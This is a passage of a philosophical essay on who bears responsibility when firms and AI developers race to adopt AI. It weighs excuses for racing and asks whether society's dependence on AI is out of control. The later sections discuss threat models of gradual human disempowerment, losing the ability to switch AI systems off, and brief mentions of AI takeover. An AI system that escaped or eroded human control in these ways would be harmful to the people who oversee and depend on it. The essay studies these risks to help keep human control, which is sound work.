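The companies that develop the most advanced AI are a good test of these pleas, because many of their staff have publicly described the pressure on them. In July 2026, employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control it, and that every company and country is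 under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A developer that hands its research to AI because its rivals are doing so is taking part in competitive adoption, just as a firm that buys the finished product is.

### "Someone else would have done it"

Suppose a laboratory offers a chemist a job developing chemical weapons. He thinks it would be better if nobody did this work, but he knows that someone else will take the job if he doesn't, so he might argue that accepting it makes no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of argument in a 1975 paper, which Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises. Glover judged actions only by their consequences, so he accepted that an action is not wrong if it makes no difference. But he thought people often wrongly believe that their actions make no difference.

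One common mistake is what Glover called a size illusion. A donor whose money will not end a famine may conclude that it will make no real difference to anyone, although it could save somebody's life. People also overlook harms they spread thinly across many victims. In Glover's example, bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes a single baked bean from every plate. No villager would miss one bean, but the whole village goes without lunch. Each bandit has taken as many beans as one plate held, so Glover counts him as having stolen one lunch.

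Firms in the additive version of the ten-firm example are like the bandits. A firm that adopts AI takes only 1 from each rival, but 9 in total. The plea that another firm would adopt in its place is also false here. The nine rivals choose independently, so if one firm refuses, there is one fewer adopter.

When all ten firms adopt in the threshold version, each firm can truthfully plead that its own adoption made no difference. Glover compares such cases to elections, in which extra votes change nothing once a candidate has enough to win. But as Thompson pointed out, if this plea excuses one person, it may have to excuse everyone, which would leave nobody responsible.

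A defender could accept this conclusion, which follows from some of the formal tests. But it is hard to accept in a case Derek Parfit discussed, similar to that of the two snipers who shoot the same victim at once. Neither man made the victim die sooner, yet it seems absurd that neither did anything wrong. Parfit at first concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

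Parfit (1988) later changed his mind, and argued in *What We Together Do* that we never need to appeal to what people do together, because we can judge each person by what they had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think that he was committing murder. If they planned the killing, each did wrong by agreeing to it, since this made the other more likely to shoot. The case is hardest if they had no plan but each was certain that the other would shoot. Parfit thought that their blame might then depend on their motives.

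On Parfit's later view, a firm in the threshold version should consider how likely its refusal is to help. Suppose it cares about all ten firms equally. It loses 3 by refusing, but if exactly five of its rivals adopt, its refusal saves the ten firms a total of 70. It should refuse if it thinks the chance of exactly five adopting is greater than 3 in 70, or about 4 percent. A firm that cares only about itself would refuse only if it thought the chance was above about 43 percent. If each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of adopting, the chance of exactly five is nearly 7 percent, so the impartial firm should still refuse. If each has a 90 percent chance, the chance of exactly five falls below 1 percent, and the firm can reasonably adopt. The plea therefore works only for a firm that has good reason to be almost certain that refusing would not help.

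Refusing may also influence what others do later. Glover describes spirals, such as when a political party loses votes because it has been losing votes. If firms adopt AI in turn, the third firm's adoption may persuade the fourth to adopt, and a firm that considers only its direct effect will underestimate the harm it does.

Developers can make a stronger version of this plea by saying that someone worse would have done it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Thompson's objection does not defeat this version, because the plea cannot excuse everyone when the least careful developer is unable to use it.

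But any developer may think of itself as one of the careful ones, so outsiders need evidence that it is. The argument also weakens as a developer pulls ahead, because the leader does much to set the pace. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's February policy partly allowed for the case of a leading developer. The company promised to delay development if necessary when it had, or was about to have, a highly capable model and there was clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. A developer with a narrow lead would not meet that condition.

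### "We did not know"

Nobody knows exactly how much harm a given amount of AI adoption will do, and even developers that test their own systems may not learn how dangerous those systems are. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

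Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An oil executive who did not foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure is still not excused if he should have known that such mistakes were likely, for example because the crew had strong incentives to finish quickly. Thompson adds that how much care we expect should depend partly on how much is at stake. By this standard, a developer is not excused just because it did not know exactly how its systems would do harm.

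*Pacing the Frontier* makes it very hard for its signatories to plead ignorance of the risk it describes. They were employees and did not necessarily sign on behalf of their companies. But when a company's chief executive or chief scientist has signed such a warning, the board has good reason to ask about it.

The statement concerns the automation of AI research, so someone could sign it without having thought about layoffs or what happens to governments that no longer need their citizens. Amodei (2026) was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he listed serious economic disruption among AI's risks and wrote that a commercial race to the bottom could make these risks worse.

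A person can be to blame for taking a risk without knowing that harm will follow. We blame a driver who overtakes on a blind bend, for example, even if he did not know that a car was coming. But some people think the risk from AI is small. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump called such concerns exaggerated. Someone with good reasons to think so might have an excuse if the harm occurred, but someone who had publicly described the risk as serious would not.

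Critics doubt that the developers' warnings are sincere. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. Sacks wrote that if they did not, we would know that their calls for a slowdown were either a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, or an election-season trick. Berkowitz also suggests that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

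Insincere warnings would be poor evidence of what executives believed, but an executive who used this as a defence would have to admit to misleading the public. Commercial motives are also less likely to explain a warning like that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Whatever the executives' motives, governments and investors who heard the warnings now have reason to find out whether they are true.

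### "We had no choice"

Aristotle imagined a sea captain who must throw his cargo overboard in a storm or lose his ship. Thompson thinks officials who say they had no choice are usually in a similar position. They mean that they did not choose their options, but they still had more than one. We should therefore ask what options they had and judge them by which they chose. For example, regulators may have had to let oil companies take the greater risks of drilling in deep water, but they could still have insisted that the companies spend more on safety.

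*Pacing the Frontier* describes pressure rather than compulsion. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of its signatories, writes that no actor is "willing" to stop alone, which does not mean that none is able to. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The delay did not slow OpenAI's research, but it suggests that a leading developer can sometimes put off a large financial gain.

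Anthropic's change of policy in February is a harder test. Under the original 2023 policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separated what Anthropic would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations by itself. (Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.)

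Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. It was often unclear whether a model had reached a dangerous level, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from others. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

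None of these reasons shows that Anthropic had no choice. When it was unsure about a model, it had introduced the safeguards anyway. If it could not meet the strictest requirements, the old policy required it to pause. Anthropic's real objection was to pausing while its competitors continued. An executive raised this objection with TIME, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, so nothing forced it to change the policy in February.

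A board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In Homer's story, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them sing. A pledge to pause has a similar purpose. A company needs it most when its rivals are moving ahead, so it is odd to give it up because they might. Anthropic could reply that staying tied up kept Ulysses's ship safe, whereas a developer that pauses alone may not make anyone safer.

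This is a serious reply, and it was more honest to change the policy openly than to keep it and break it later. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. If other developers drew the same conclusion, Anthropic may have helped start one of Glover's spirals.

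Like the captain, Anthropic remained responsible for the choices it still had. The February policy required it to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and, in some circumstances, to have outside experts review those reports. Anthropic could blame competition for neglecting such duties only if meeting them was too expensive or slow for a company in its position.

### Is slowing down the greater wrong?

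Some people who refuse to slow down think they are acting rightly, so they are not asking for an excuse. Amodei has written that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI could bring such cures sooner, people will die because of a delay, and nobody will know which deaths AI would have prevented.

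Critics of the September proposals put more weight on China. Sacks and others argued that if American companies slowed down, less scrupulous rivals would catch up. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) also opposed the plan. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allows, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

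Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". To assess it, we would need to know which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. China's leaders could also make the same argument about the United States, so the argument would justify both countries in racing, however dangerous the race became.

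Even if the fear of China is well founded, it does not justify every kind of racing. If American companies are two years ahead of China, they could all slow down for a year and still be ahead. Their competition with one another would then need a different defence. Amodei's argument implies that companies could slow down to some extent, so he cannot use it to show that they had no choice.

### "It is unfair that we alone should bear the cost"

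A firm might admit that it could have stopped but object that its rivals would have taken its customers. In both versions of the ten-firm example, a firm that refuses while the other nine adopt ends up worse off than any of them. In the additive version, its refusal also makes the other nine better off. It seems unfair to ask the most conscientious firm to make a sacrifice that rewards the others.

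Glover thinks that someone who stops helping to push a car imposes a burden on the others, who must push harder, but that someone who does not vote imposes none, because the other voters have no extra work. Other philosophers think that failing to do your part can be unfair even if it costs the others nothing. On either view, the duty is to do your part in something that others are already doing, so walking away from the car is not unfair to anyone if nobody else is pushing it.

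This plea concerns fairness between the firms, but many of the people harmed are outside them. Suppose several factories poison a river and one refuses to stop until the rest do. It may have a fair complaint against the other factories, but that doesn't justify harming the people downstream. If its own waste makes some of them ill, it should stop, even though its competitors will benefit.

The factory's owner has a better reply if the other factories' waste would make the same people just as ill anyway, because stopping alone would then ruin the business and help nobody. But the owner could still offer to stop if enough of the others did.

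The ten firms could make such an offer in the threshold version. If one firm promised to refuse as long as at least four others did, it would not risk refusing alone. If five firms made this promise and kept it, they would prevent the loss. The five firms that refused would still be worse off than the five that adopted, but they could reasonably ask the adopters to share some of their gain.

Anthropic's February policy made a promise of this general kind. Anthropic would match or exceed the protections of competitors that had, or were close to having, highly capable models, and would delay its own models until it had done so. This applied if Anthropic had strong evidence that every one of those competitors could make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risks. If only one competitor introduced a better safeguard that Anthropic could also afford, Anthropic would make a significant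 effort to match it but would not necessarily delay its models.

This is more than a company would offer if it wanted only to win. But one careless competitor could release Anthropic from the stronger promise, and Anthropic would judge for itself whether the conditions applied. In the threshold version, five refusals are enough, so a firm that insisted on all ten would be asking for more than it needed. The same may be true of AI developers, depending on how much damage a single careless one could do. If one developer could cause a catastrophe by itself, Anthropic was right to make the stronger promise depend on all of them.

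### Do rivals have a duty to seek an agreement?

People who say they cannot stop alone imply that stopping would be worthwhile if others joined them. If they mean it, they have a strong reason to find out whether others would. They could be to blame for never trying to find out, like the strangers who find an injured man and fail to organise.

Public statements strengthen this duty. A company that thinks it is the only one worried about a race has little reason to propose a slowdown, because it expects the others to refuse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly to establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

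By September, the leaders of four rival companies had little reason to doubt one another's interest in a slowdown. Within nine hours of Amodei publishing his call for one, Elon Musk and Altman had agreed with him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called his proposal the right direction. None of the four had promised any specific action. But they had said that restraint is necessary, so they owe the public an explanation if they make no serious effort to arrange it.

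A serious effort would include proposing what "slow" means and how outsiders could check it. Berkowitz noted that the four had yet to agree on either. The effort need not succeed. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, warned in a comment on the July statement that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. Companies can have a duty to seek an agreement without having a right to set its terms. Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and the people who must live with its decisions have good reason to want a say.

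Competition law makes it risky for rival companies to agree to slow down. In the United States, a company can usually decide by itself to produce less, but an agreement between rivals to do so may be illegal because it can deprive customers of cheaper or better products. Customers who believed companies had made such an agreement might sue, and fear of a lawsuit could discourage companies from even publicly offering to slow down together.

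This is a bigger obstacle to some kinds of cooperation than to others. If two companies agree to delay their next models, they are obviously limiting what customers can buy, but it is not obvious that they are doing so if they share a method for testing models.

An exemption from competition law could protect honest talks about a slowdown, but companies might also use it to raise prices or keep out new competitors. Guidance from regulators would be easier to revise than an exemption, though it might not stop customers from suing.

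Competition law gives companies a reasonable excuse for not signing a private agreement to slow down, but not for failing to ask the government to permit one or to impose the same limits on everybody. They would have no excuse if they blamed the law in public while lobbying against those limits in private.

### Firms that only use AI

Most firms that adopt AI are much less powerful than the companies that develop it. Suppose a bookkeeping firm has eight employees, and its competitors have automated most of their work and halved their prices. If the firm adopts the same software, it can keep five employees. Otherwise, it will close within a year and all eight will lose their jobs.

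The owner can say with some confidence that if she hadn't adopted AI, someone else would have, because her competitors already have. Her customers would leave for firms that use AI, so refusing might not reduce how much bookkeeping AI does. She can also plead ignorance more easily than a developer can. She has no research staff, and nobody could reasonably expect her to forecast how automation will affect the whole economy. A developer's chief scientist is in a much better position to investigate such risks, and often has a duty to.

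Her claim that she had no choice is stronger too, though still not literally true. Like the captain, she must lose something whatever she does. But she decides how long to wait, how much notice to give the three employees she dismisses, and whether anyone left at the firm can still check the software's work. The pressure on her prices would not excuse dismissing them by email on the day she installs the software.

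It would be especially unfair to expect her to stop alone, since she would lose her business and probably save no jobs. She also could not easily arrange an agreement among thousands of bookkeepers, though she could support a trade association that tried. She still owes her former employees an explanation, but they may have little reason to blame her once they have heard it.

Large adopters have less of an excuse. When Block laid off staff, its chief executive predicted that most companies would soon reach the same conclusion. Block could not then say that it had never considered what other companies might do. It also could not easily say that it was only following them, since by his own account most had yet to decide. A company that moves early and expects others to follow has more influence over what happens next than a bookkeeper who is one of the last to adopt. Whether Block deserves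 blame also depends on how badly it needed the savings and what it did for the people it dismissed.

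## Whether an outcome with no single author is an outcome out of control

A bookkeeper whose rivals have all automated still decides when and how her own firm adopts AI. But she has almost no influence over how far society as a whole comes to depend on it, and much larger companies may not have much more. If the same is true of everyone, it is tempting to conclude that society's dependence on AI is out of control. The argument goes like this:

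1. A party controls a matter only if it can set an attainable goal for it and reliably reach that goal.
2. No single firm or state can do this for society's overall dependence on AI.
3. Firms and states have no procedure for doing it together.
4. So nobody controls society's overall dependence on AI.
5. Somebody once controlled it.
6. So control over it has been lost.

Society depends on AI to the extent that people would struggle to manage without it. Lines 4 and 6 follow from the other lines, so anyone who disputes them has to challenge the definition of control, the claims about what firms and states can do alone or together, or the claim about the past.

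### What control requires

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who write about losing control of AI rarely explain what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals that people reach only by luck, such as winning a lottery.

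On this definition, control depends mainly on whether people can get what they want, and less on whether they can command particular things. A farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even if his harvest is good. A shepherd with a good dog can take his flock where he likes without directing each sheep.

Chin and colleagues think that a party in control must meet four requirements:

- It must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. A tourist who finds the road to the airport blocked can take another road or book a later flight, but one who refuses to change his plans may lose his whole holiday.
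- It needs a working control loop, which means that it keeps finding out what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting. A heating system with a thermostat does this for the temperature of a room.
- It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard.
- The goals of its parts must fit its own goals well enough. A delivery company does not mind if a driver also wants to learn the guitar, as long as he delivers the parcels on time.

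Whether somebody is in control also depends on which person and which level of activity we ask about. A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time, while its driver controls how he handles the lorry. People can lose control of something minor without losing control of what matters to them, as when they miss a train but still get to work.

Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If people flood a court with fake evidence made by AI, the judges may no longer be able to decide cases reliably, even though no AI system has taken over the court. Competitive adoption could have a similar effect. The ten firms harm one another although no AI system controls the market, so someone looking only for an AI system that had seized power would miss the problem.

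### Acting alone and acting together

No company can decide how much AI the whole world uses. A state has more power, at least at home, and could require hospitals and banks to keep enough trained staff to work without AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička criticises predictions of gradual disempowerment. He points out that the European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a tradition of protecting workers, while the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy. He therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

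Rivalry limits what each state can do. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would effectively have to rely on military AI, because removing it from their armed forces would endanger their countries. But an expensive goal can still be attainable. If a state could keep its hospitals able to work without AI by spending slightly more on health care, it controls that part of its dependence, whether or not it chooses to pay. The claim that no single state is in control is most convincing for military AI and for the world as a whole, and much less convincing for what large states allow at home.

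Could firms and states be in control together? Chin and colleagues say that humanity has no "defined locus of authority", no explicit objectives, and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge as billions of people and many institutions argue, trade and copy one another.

But Chin and colleagues also think a group can be in control with nobody in charge. Nobody tells the world's mathematicians what to prove, and it is not clear who counts as a mathematician, yet they reliably produce new mathematics. Chin and colleagues infer from this that the field has a goal and is working towards it. If they are right, firms and states could have joint control even though they have no joint procedure.

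Such inferences could easily go too far. The ten firms in the additive version reliably end at −7, but it would be absurd to infer that −7 was their goal. We need evidence besides the result itself that the members want it. Mathematicians would be disappointed without new theorems, whereas all ten firms would be glad to avoid their loss. Many people want what AI can do for them, but there is little sign that they want any particular level of dependence on it. The argument therefore needs to assume a little more than line 3, namely that firms and states have neither a joint procedure nor a shared goal that their separate choices reliably serve.

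States could still create a procedure. Chin and colleagues mention the United Nations' development goals and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as goals that much of humanity has agreed on. But agreeing on a goal is only part of controlling the outcome. Global greenhouse gas emissions kept rising after governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests, as a joint goal for military AI, that each country insist that its adversaries keep their weapons under human control. A country could want this without trusting enemy officers, as long as it thought that fully autonomous weapons, which might pursue military objectives without any compassion, were more dangerous. A human officer can also refuse an order, and the paper credits human control with helping the world avoid nuclear war.

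Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would keep such promises. They argue that a treaty to halt AI development would be ineffective without a way to verify it, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and armies want the capabilities the treaty would forbid. A treaty on human control would face a similar problem, since outsiders can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose a target. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the states would have a goal but no reliable way to find out what was happening.

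Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on deterrence instead, with states threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. This might restrain a few enormous projects whose data centres are easy to find. It would do little about gradual dependence on AI, because there is no single project to sabotage when thousands of firms replace their clerks with it.

It is fair to say that firms and states currently have no way to jointly limit society's overall dependence on AI. This reflects the institutions they have built so far. It does not follow from the number of parties involved, and it could change.

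### Did anyone ever have control?

Edward Lee's *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) argues that we are not, but only because we never had control to lose. Lee doubts that "we" could mean humanity, because he finds it absurd that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. He doesn't think engineers are in control either. After 40 years of writing software, he came to see the idea that people design technology from the top down as an illusion, which he calls "digital creationism".

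Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain. Boatbuilders in Brittany copied existing boats, and nobody could copy a boat that had sunk, so in a sense the sea designed the boats. Lee thinks software develops similarly. Programmers introduce variations, but what survives depends more on their tools and the people who adopt their products. The products also change their users, who then change the products. This process is hard to control because each attempt to steer it also changes the conditions in which it develops.

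Lee thinks we can nudge technology with incentives, penalties and public education, and notes that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. If nudges reliably steer technology towards an outcome that people have chosen, those people control it by Chin and colleagues' definition. Lee gives good reasons to doubt that anybody designs technology as a whole, but control does not require design. Chin and colleagues make a similar reply to social theorists who think that outsiders can disturb a social system but never control it. Lee would have a stronger case if nudges seldom worked, and his complaint that privacy laws have done little to protect privacy is some evidence that they seldom do.

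A simpler problem with the claim that somebody once controlled society's dependence on AI is that fifty years ago there was hardly any such dependence. There would have been hardly any whatever people did, so they did not control how low it was. Ordinary people did not fully control the institutions that served them either. Those institutions needed people, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, and this gave people bargaining power, but it did not let them set a goal for the whole economy and reach it.

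So line 5 is probably false as it stands, and without it nothing shows that control has been lost. But people did have a valuable ability to reverse their decisions about technology easily. A bank that disliked its first computer program could go back to its clerks. Society could lose that ability even if nobody ever controlled its overall use of technology.

### Why an off switch may not be enough

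One objection is that people can change their minds just as easily now, because every adopter can switch its AI systems off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, accepts that switching systems off is often a practical safeguard. It works when people notice a danger in time, know which machines are causing it, and can stop them without causing something worse. These conditions often hold for one model running on known hardware.

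Control is harder to keep when several organisations' systems act on one another's outputs, because stopping one system may not stop the rest. Dependence also makes control harder, since a company may have the legal right and physical access to switch off its system but no other way to do the work. The Sienickis therefore ask whether people can reverse a decision to delegate in practice, rather than whether they still have the formal right to.

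Even if each firm could switch off its own system, it might not be able to reduce society's overall dependence by doing so. In the threshold version, if all ten firms had adopted and only one switched off, that firm would only hurt itself.

How easily one firm can reverse its adoption of AI may also depend on what other firms have done. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant. The company reported that the assistant did the work of 700 people, held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven minutes for its staff. But service became much worse in unusual cases. Klarna's chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire people again.

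Klarna lost control of the quality of its service for a while and then took steps to regain it. It could do so because plenty of people still knew how to do the work. If every company had made the same change and kept it for 20 years, there might have been few experienced people left to hire.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which nobody could now switch off without immense harm. The comparison is less alarming than they intend. People cannot do without electricity, but engineers can repair the grid and governments can regulate it, so few people would say it is out of control. Control depends more on whether people can change how a system works while they continue to use it than on how much harm switching it off would do. A hospital that cannot manage without diagnostic software may still be in control if it can correct the software's mistakes, decide which patients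 to use it for, and change supplier.

Changing supplier may not help much, however, if there are few suppliers and their products share the same faults. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies held 88 percent of the market for selling businesses access to large language models. Civilisation has been resilient partly because different institutions made different mistakes, and it becomes less resilient if they all rely on similar models.

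Some people think delegation would increase our control. The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI systems which shared our aims could handle complex problems better than we do. This can be true. A director who hires good drivers will get more parcels delivered than one who drives every lorry herself.

But an AI system has to share the aims of someone in particular. In the additive version of the ten-firm example, a perfectly loyal and very wise adviser would still tell each firm to adopt, and the firms would still harm one another. The adviser might also recommend an agreement between the firms, but someone would still have to enforce it.

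### Will people push back in time?

Jedlička objects to predictions of gradual disempowerment mainly because they leave out people's reactions. He thinks they include feedback that worsens the problem, such as growing dependence, but none that would slow it. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union, demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise better than earlier generations did.

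A prediction of disaster can also prevent the disaster by frightening people into action. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in the course of society caused by people's expectation of extremely powerful AI, perhaps before such AI exists. The break might stop the technology from ever being developed.

This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as inevitable, but a weaker reason to think that anyone is in control. If riots, strikes and hasty laws determined how society used AI, the result could again be one that nobody chose. Jedlička accepts that the outcome of such conflicts is very hard to predict, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also expects many people to earn their living from the AI industry and to defend it.

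The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, even though employers needed workers at the time. Strikers lose leverage as AI takes over their work, so resistance is more likely to succeed early than late. Jedlička himself warns that societies' past success in correcting their mistakes doesn't guarantee future success, since we would not be here to discuss it if they had failed badly enough. He allows that people could lose control permanently.

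*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether we could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge, whereas it may be too late to respond to an AI takeover, or to a coup by people using AI, once the danger is obvious. Putting takeovers and coups first is sensible if gradual problems give us enough warning. They would in the additive version, because every adoption makes things visibly worse, but in the threshold version nobody loses anything until the sixth firm adopts, and by then it is too late to go back.

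### Losing the way back

A defender of the original argument could therefore make a weaker claim. Competitive adoption might take away people's chance to control their dependence on AI, even if nobody controls it now or ever did. Lee could accept this claim because it does not assume that anyone was ever in control.

Suppose that, in the threshold version, five of the ten firms have adopted AI. The firms have no joint procedure, and none of them controls how many adopt, so by the original argument nobody is in control. But the staff and suppliers that firms need to operate without AI are still available, so a government that gained authority over all ten firms could choose any number of adopters from none to ten, and the firms would adjust.

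Now suppose a sixth firm adopts. The firms still have no joint procedure, but now the staff and suppliers are gone. The new government could order all ten firms to stop using AI, but this would not bring back what they had lost. No one can avoid the loss any longer, however much authority they have.

The sixth adoption removes the possibility of anyone gaining control of the result, though nobody had control before it. Whether control can be gained is a separate question from how large the loss is. Universal adoption leaves the firms worse off in the additive version than in the threshold version, but if the losses last only as long as the firms use AI, a government could still return all ten to 0 by ordering them to stop.

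Recoverability is also easier to investigate than control over society as a whole. The Sienickis mention independent backup systems, people who have kept their skills, and tested procedures for working without AI. A hospital could find out whether it has these by running one department without its software for a week. This test would not prove that a whole country could do the same, particularly if every hospital planned to call on the same retired doctors.

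The Sienickis also warn against inferring too much from a failure to recover. If a country has relied on AI for ten years without changing course, it may not have wanted to change. To show that it could not, we would have to explain what removed the alternatives.

The problem is deeper if people's wishes change along with their options. Chin and colleagues report a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. One experiment on one network does not show that AI will decide what humanity wants. But control requires the ability to set goals, and the option to reverse a change is of little use to people who can no longer imagine wanting to reverse it.

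People might become content with AI because it serves them well, and it would be patronising to call this a loss of control. Their contentment is no cause for alarm if they would be able to change course when they later had reason to.

Irreversible steps aren't always bad, either. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over how far apart the rails should be. Rebuilding the railways to a different width would now be extremely expensive, and hardly anyone wants to. Being able to reverse a decision matters more the more likely we are to need to. That likelihood seems much higher for AI, because even the companies that develop it are unsure what it will do.

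### Bread, ozone and an irrevocable order

An outcome can have many authors without being out of control. Farmers, millers, bakers and shoppers all affect the price of bread and none of them chooses it, yet it causes little alarm in most countries. When bread becomes scarce, its price rises and people have a reason to produce more, which tends to bring the price down again. If the price rose so far that people went hungry, a government could import grain or subsidise bakers.

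For centuries, English magistrates set the weight of a loaf according to the price of grain, until Parliament abolished the system in the first half of the nineteenth century. The government gave up close control of the price of bread, and according to the original argument, something similar has happened with AI. Few people regret the change to bread pricing, partly because the government could step in again. An outcome can therefore have many authors and still be under somebody's control, because a government that is able to intervene has control even when it chooses not to.

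Competitive adoption does not correct itself the way the price of bread does. In the additive version, the growing loss gives no firm a reason to hold back. If customers leave firms that hold back, each adoption may also add to the pressure on the rest.

People at first had no control over the damage they were doing to the ozone layer, but they gained it later. Manufacturers put chemicals called CFCs into refrigerators and spray cans, and millions of people bought them. Neither the manufacturers nor the buyers meant to damage the layer of gas that shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and for decades nobody knew they were doing so. Then scientists detected the damage. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, which they later banned, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. Chin and colleagues treat this as a working control loop for all of humanity, with the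 same three steps of finding out, deciding and acting.

So even a worldwide harm with millions of authors can come under joint control. But protecting the ozone layer was easier than limiting dependence on AI would be, for several reasons. Scientists could measure the ozone layer, but no instrument measures how much a society depends on AI. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators. The damage also didn't reduce governments' ability to act, whereas a government that has handed much of its own work to AI may find it harder to limit AI.

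Control can also be lost when there is only one author. Suppose a ruler orders his fleet to attack a foreign port, and tells his captains to ignore any later message, even from him, in case the enemy forges one. The next morning he learns that the port has surrendered. He made the decision alone and the fleet is following his orders, but he has lost control because he can no longer change those orders to stop the attack.

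Chin and colleagues would add that he has not lost control at every level. He wanted an attack on the port and will get one, but he wanted it in order to win the war with small losses, and he no longer controls whether that happens. Having a single decision-maker does not prevent this kind of mistake. Even a dictator of the kind in Braham and van Hees's theorem, who can bring about any outcome, can give up that power with one order.

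| Case | Who produced the outcome? | Could anyone control it at the time? | Was there a way back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of bread | Many buyers and sellers | Yes, a government could | Yes |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Many makers and users of CFCs | No, until governments organised | Yes, slowly |
| The ruler's order | One ruler | Yes, until he gave the order | No |
| Additive version, ten adopters | Ten firms | No | Yes, if somebody gained authority over them |
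| Threshold version, five adopters | Ten firms | No | Yes, if somebody gained authority over them |
| Threshold version, six adopters | Ten firms | No | No |

Diffuse authorship is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for losing control. The ruler lost control without it, and the price of bread has many authors but remains within a government's power. At most, diffuse authorship is evidence of lost control. If nobody chose an outcome as a whole, it is more likely that nobody could have, and we should find out whether anyone could have changed it. The evidence is stronger when nearly everyone dislikes the outcome, because somebody who could have changed it would probably have done so.

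### Responsibility without control

Someone could be responsible for society's dependence on AI even if nobody controls it. The ruler is plainly responsible for the attack on the port, although he could not stop it by the time the ships arrived. Like the drunk driver, he lost control through his own choice, since he gave the order when he was free not to and chose to make it irrevocable.

The ten firms' case is different because none of them ever controlled the joint result. But each controlled its own adoption, which can be enough to make it responsible for its contribution if it knew the risk and could reasonably have refused. Lack of joint control would excuse a firm only if responsibility for taking part required the power to decide what everyone did. On that view, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything that people do in large numbers.

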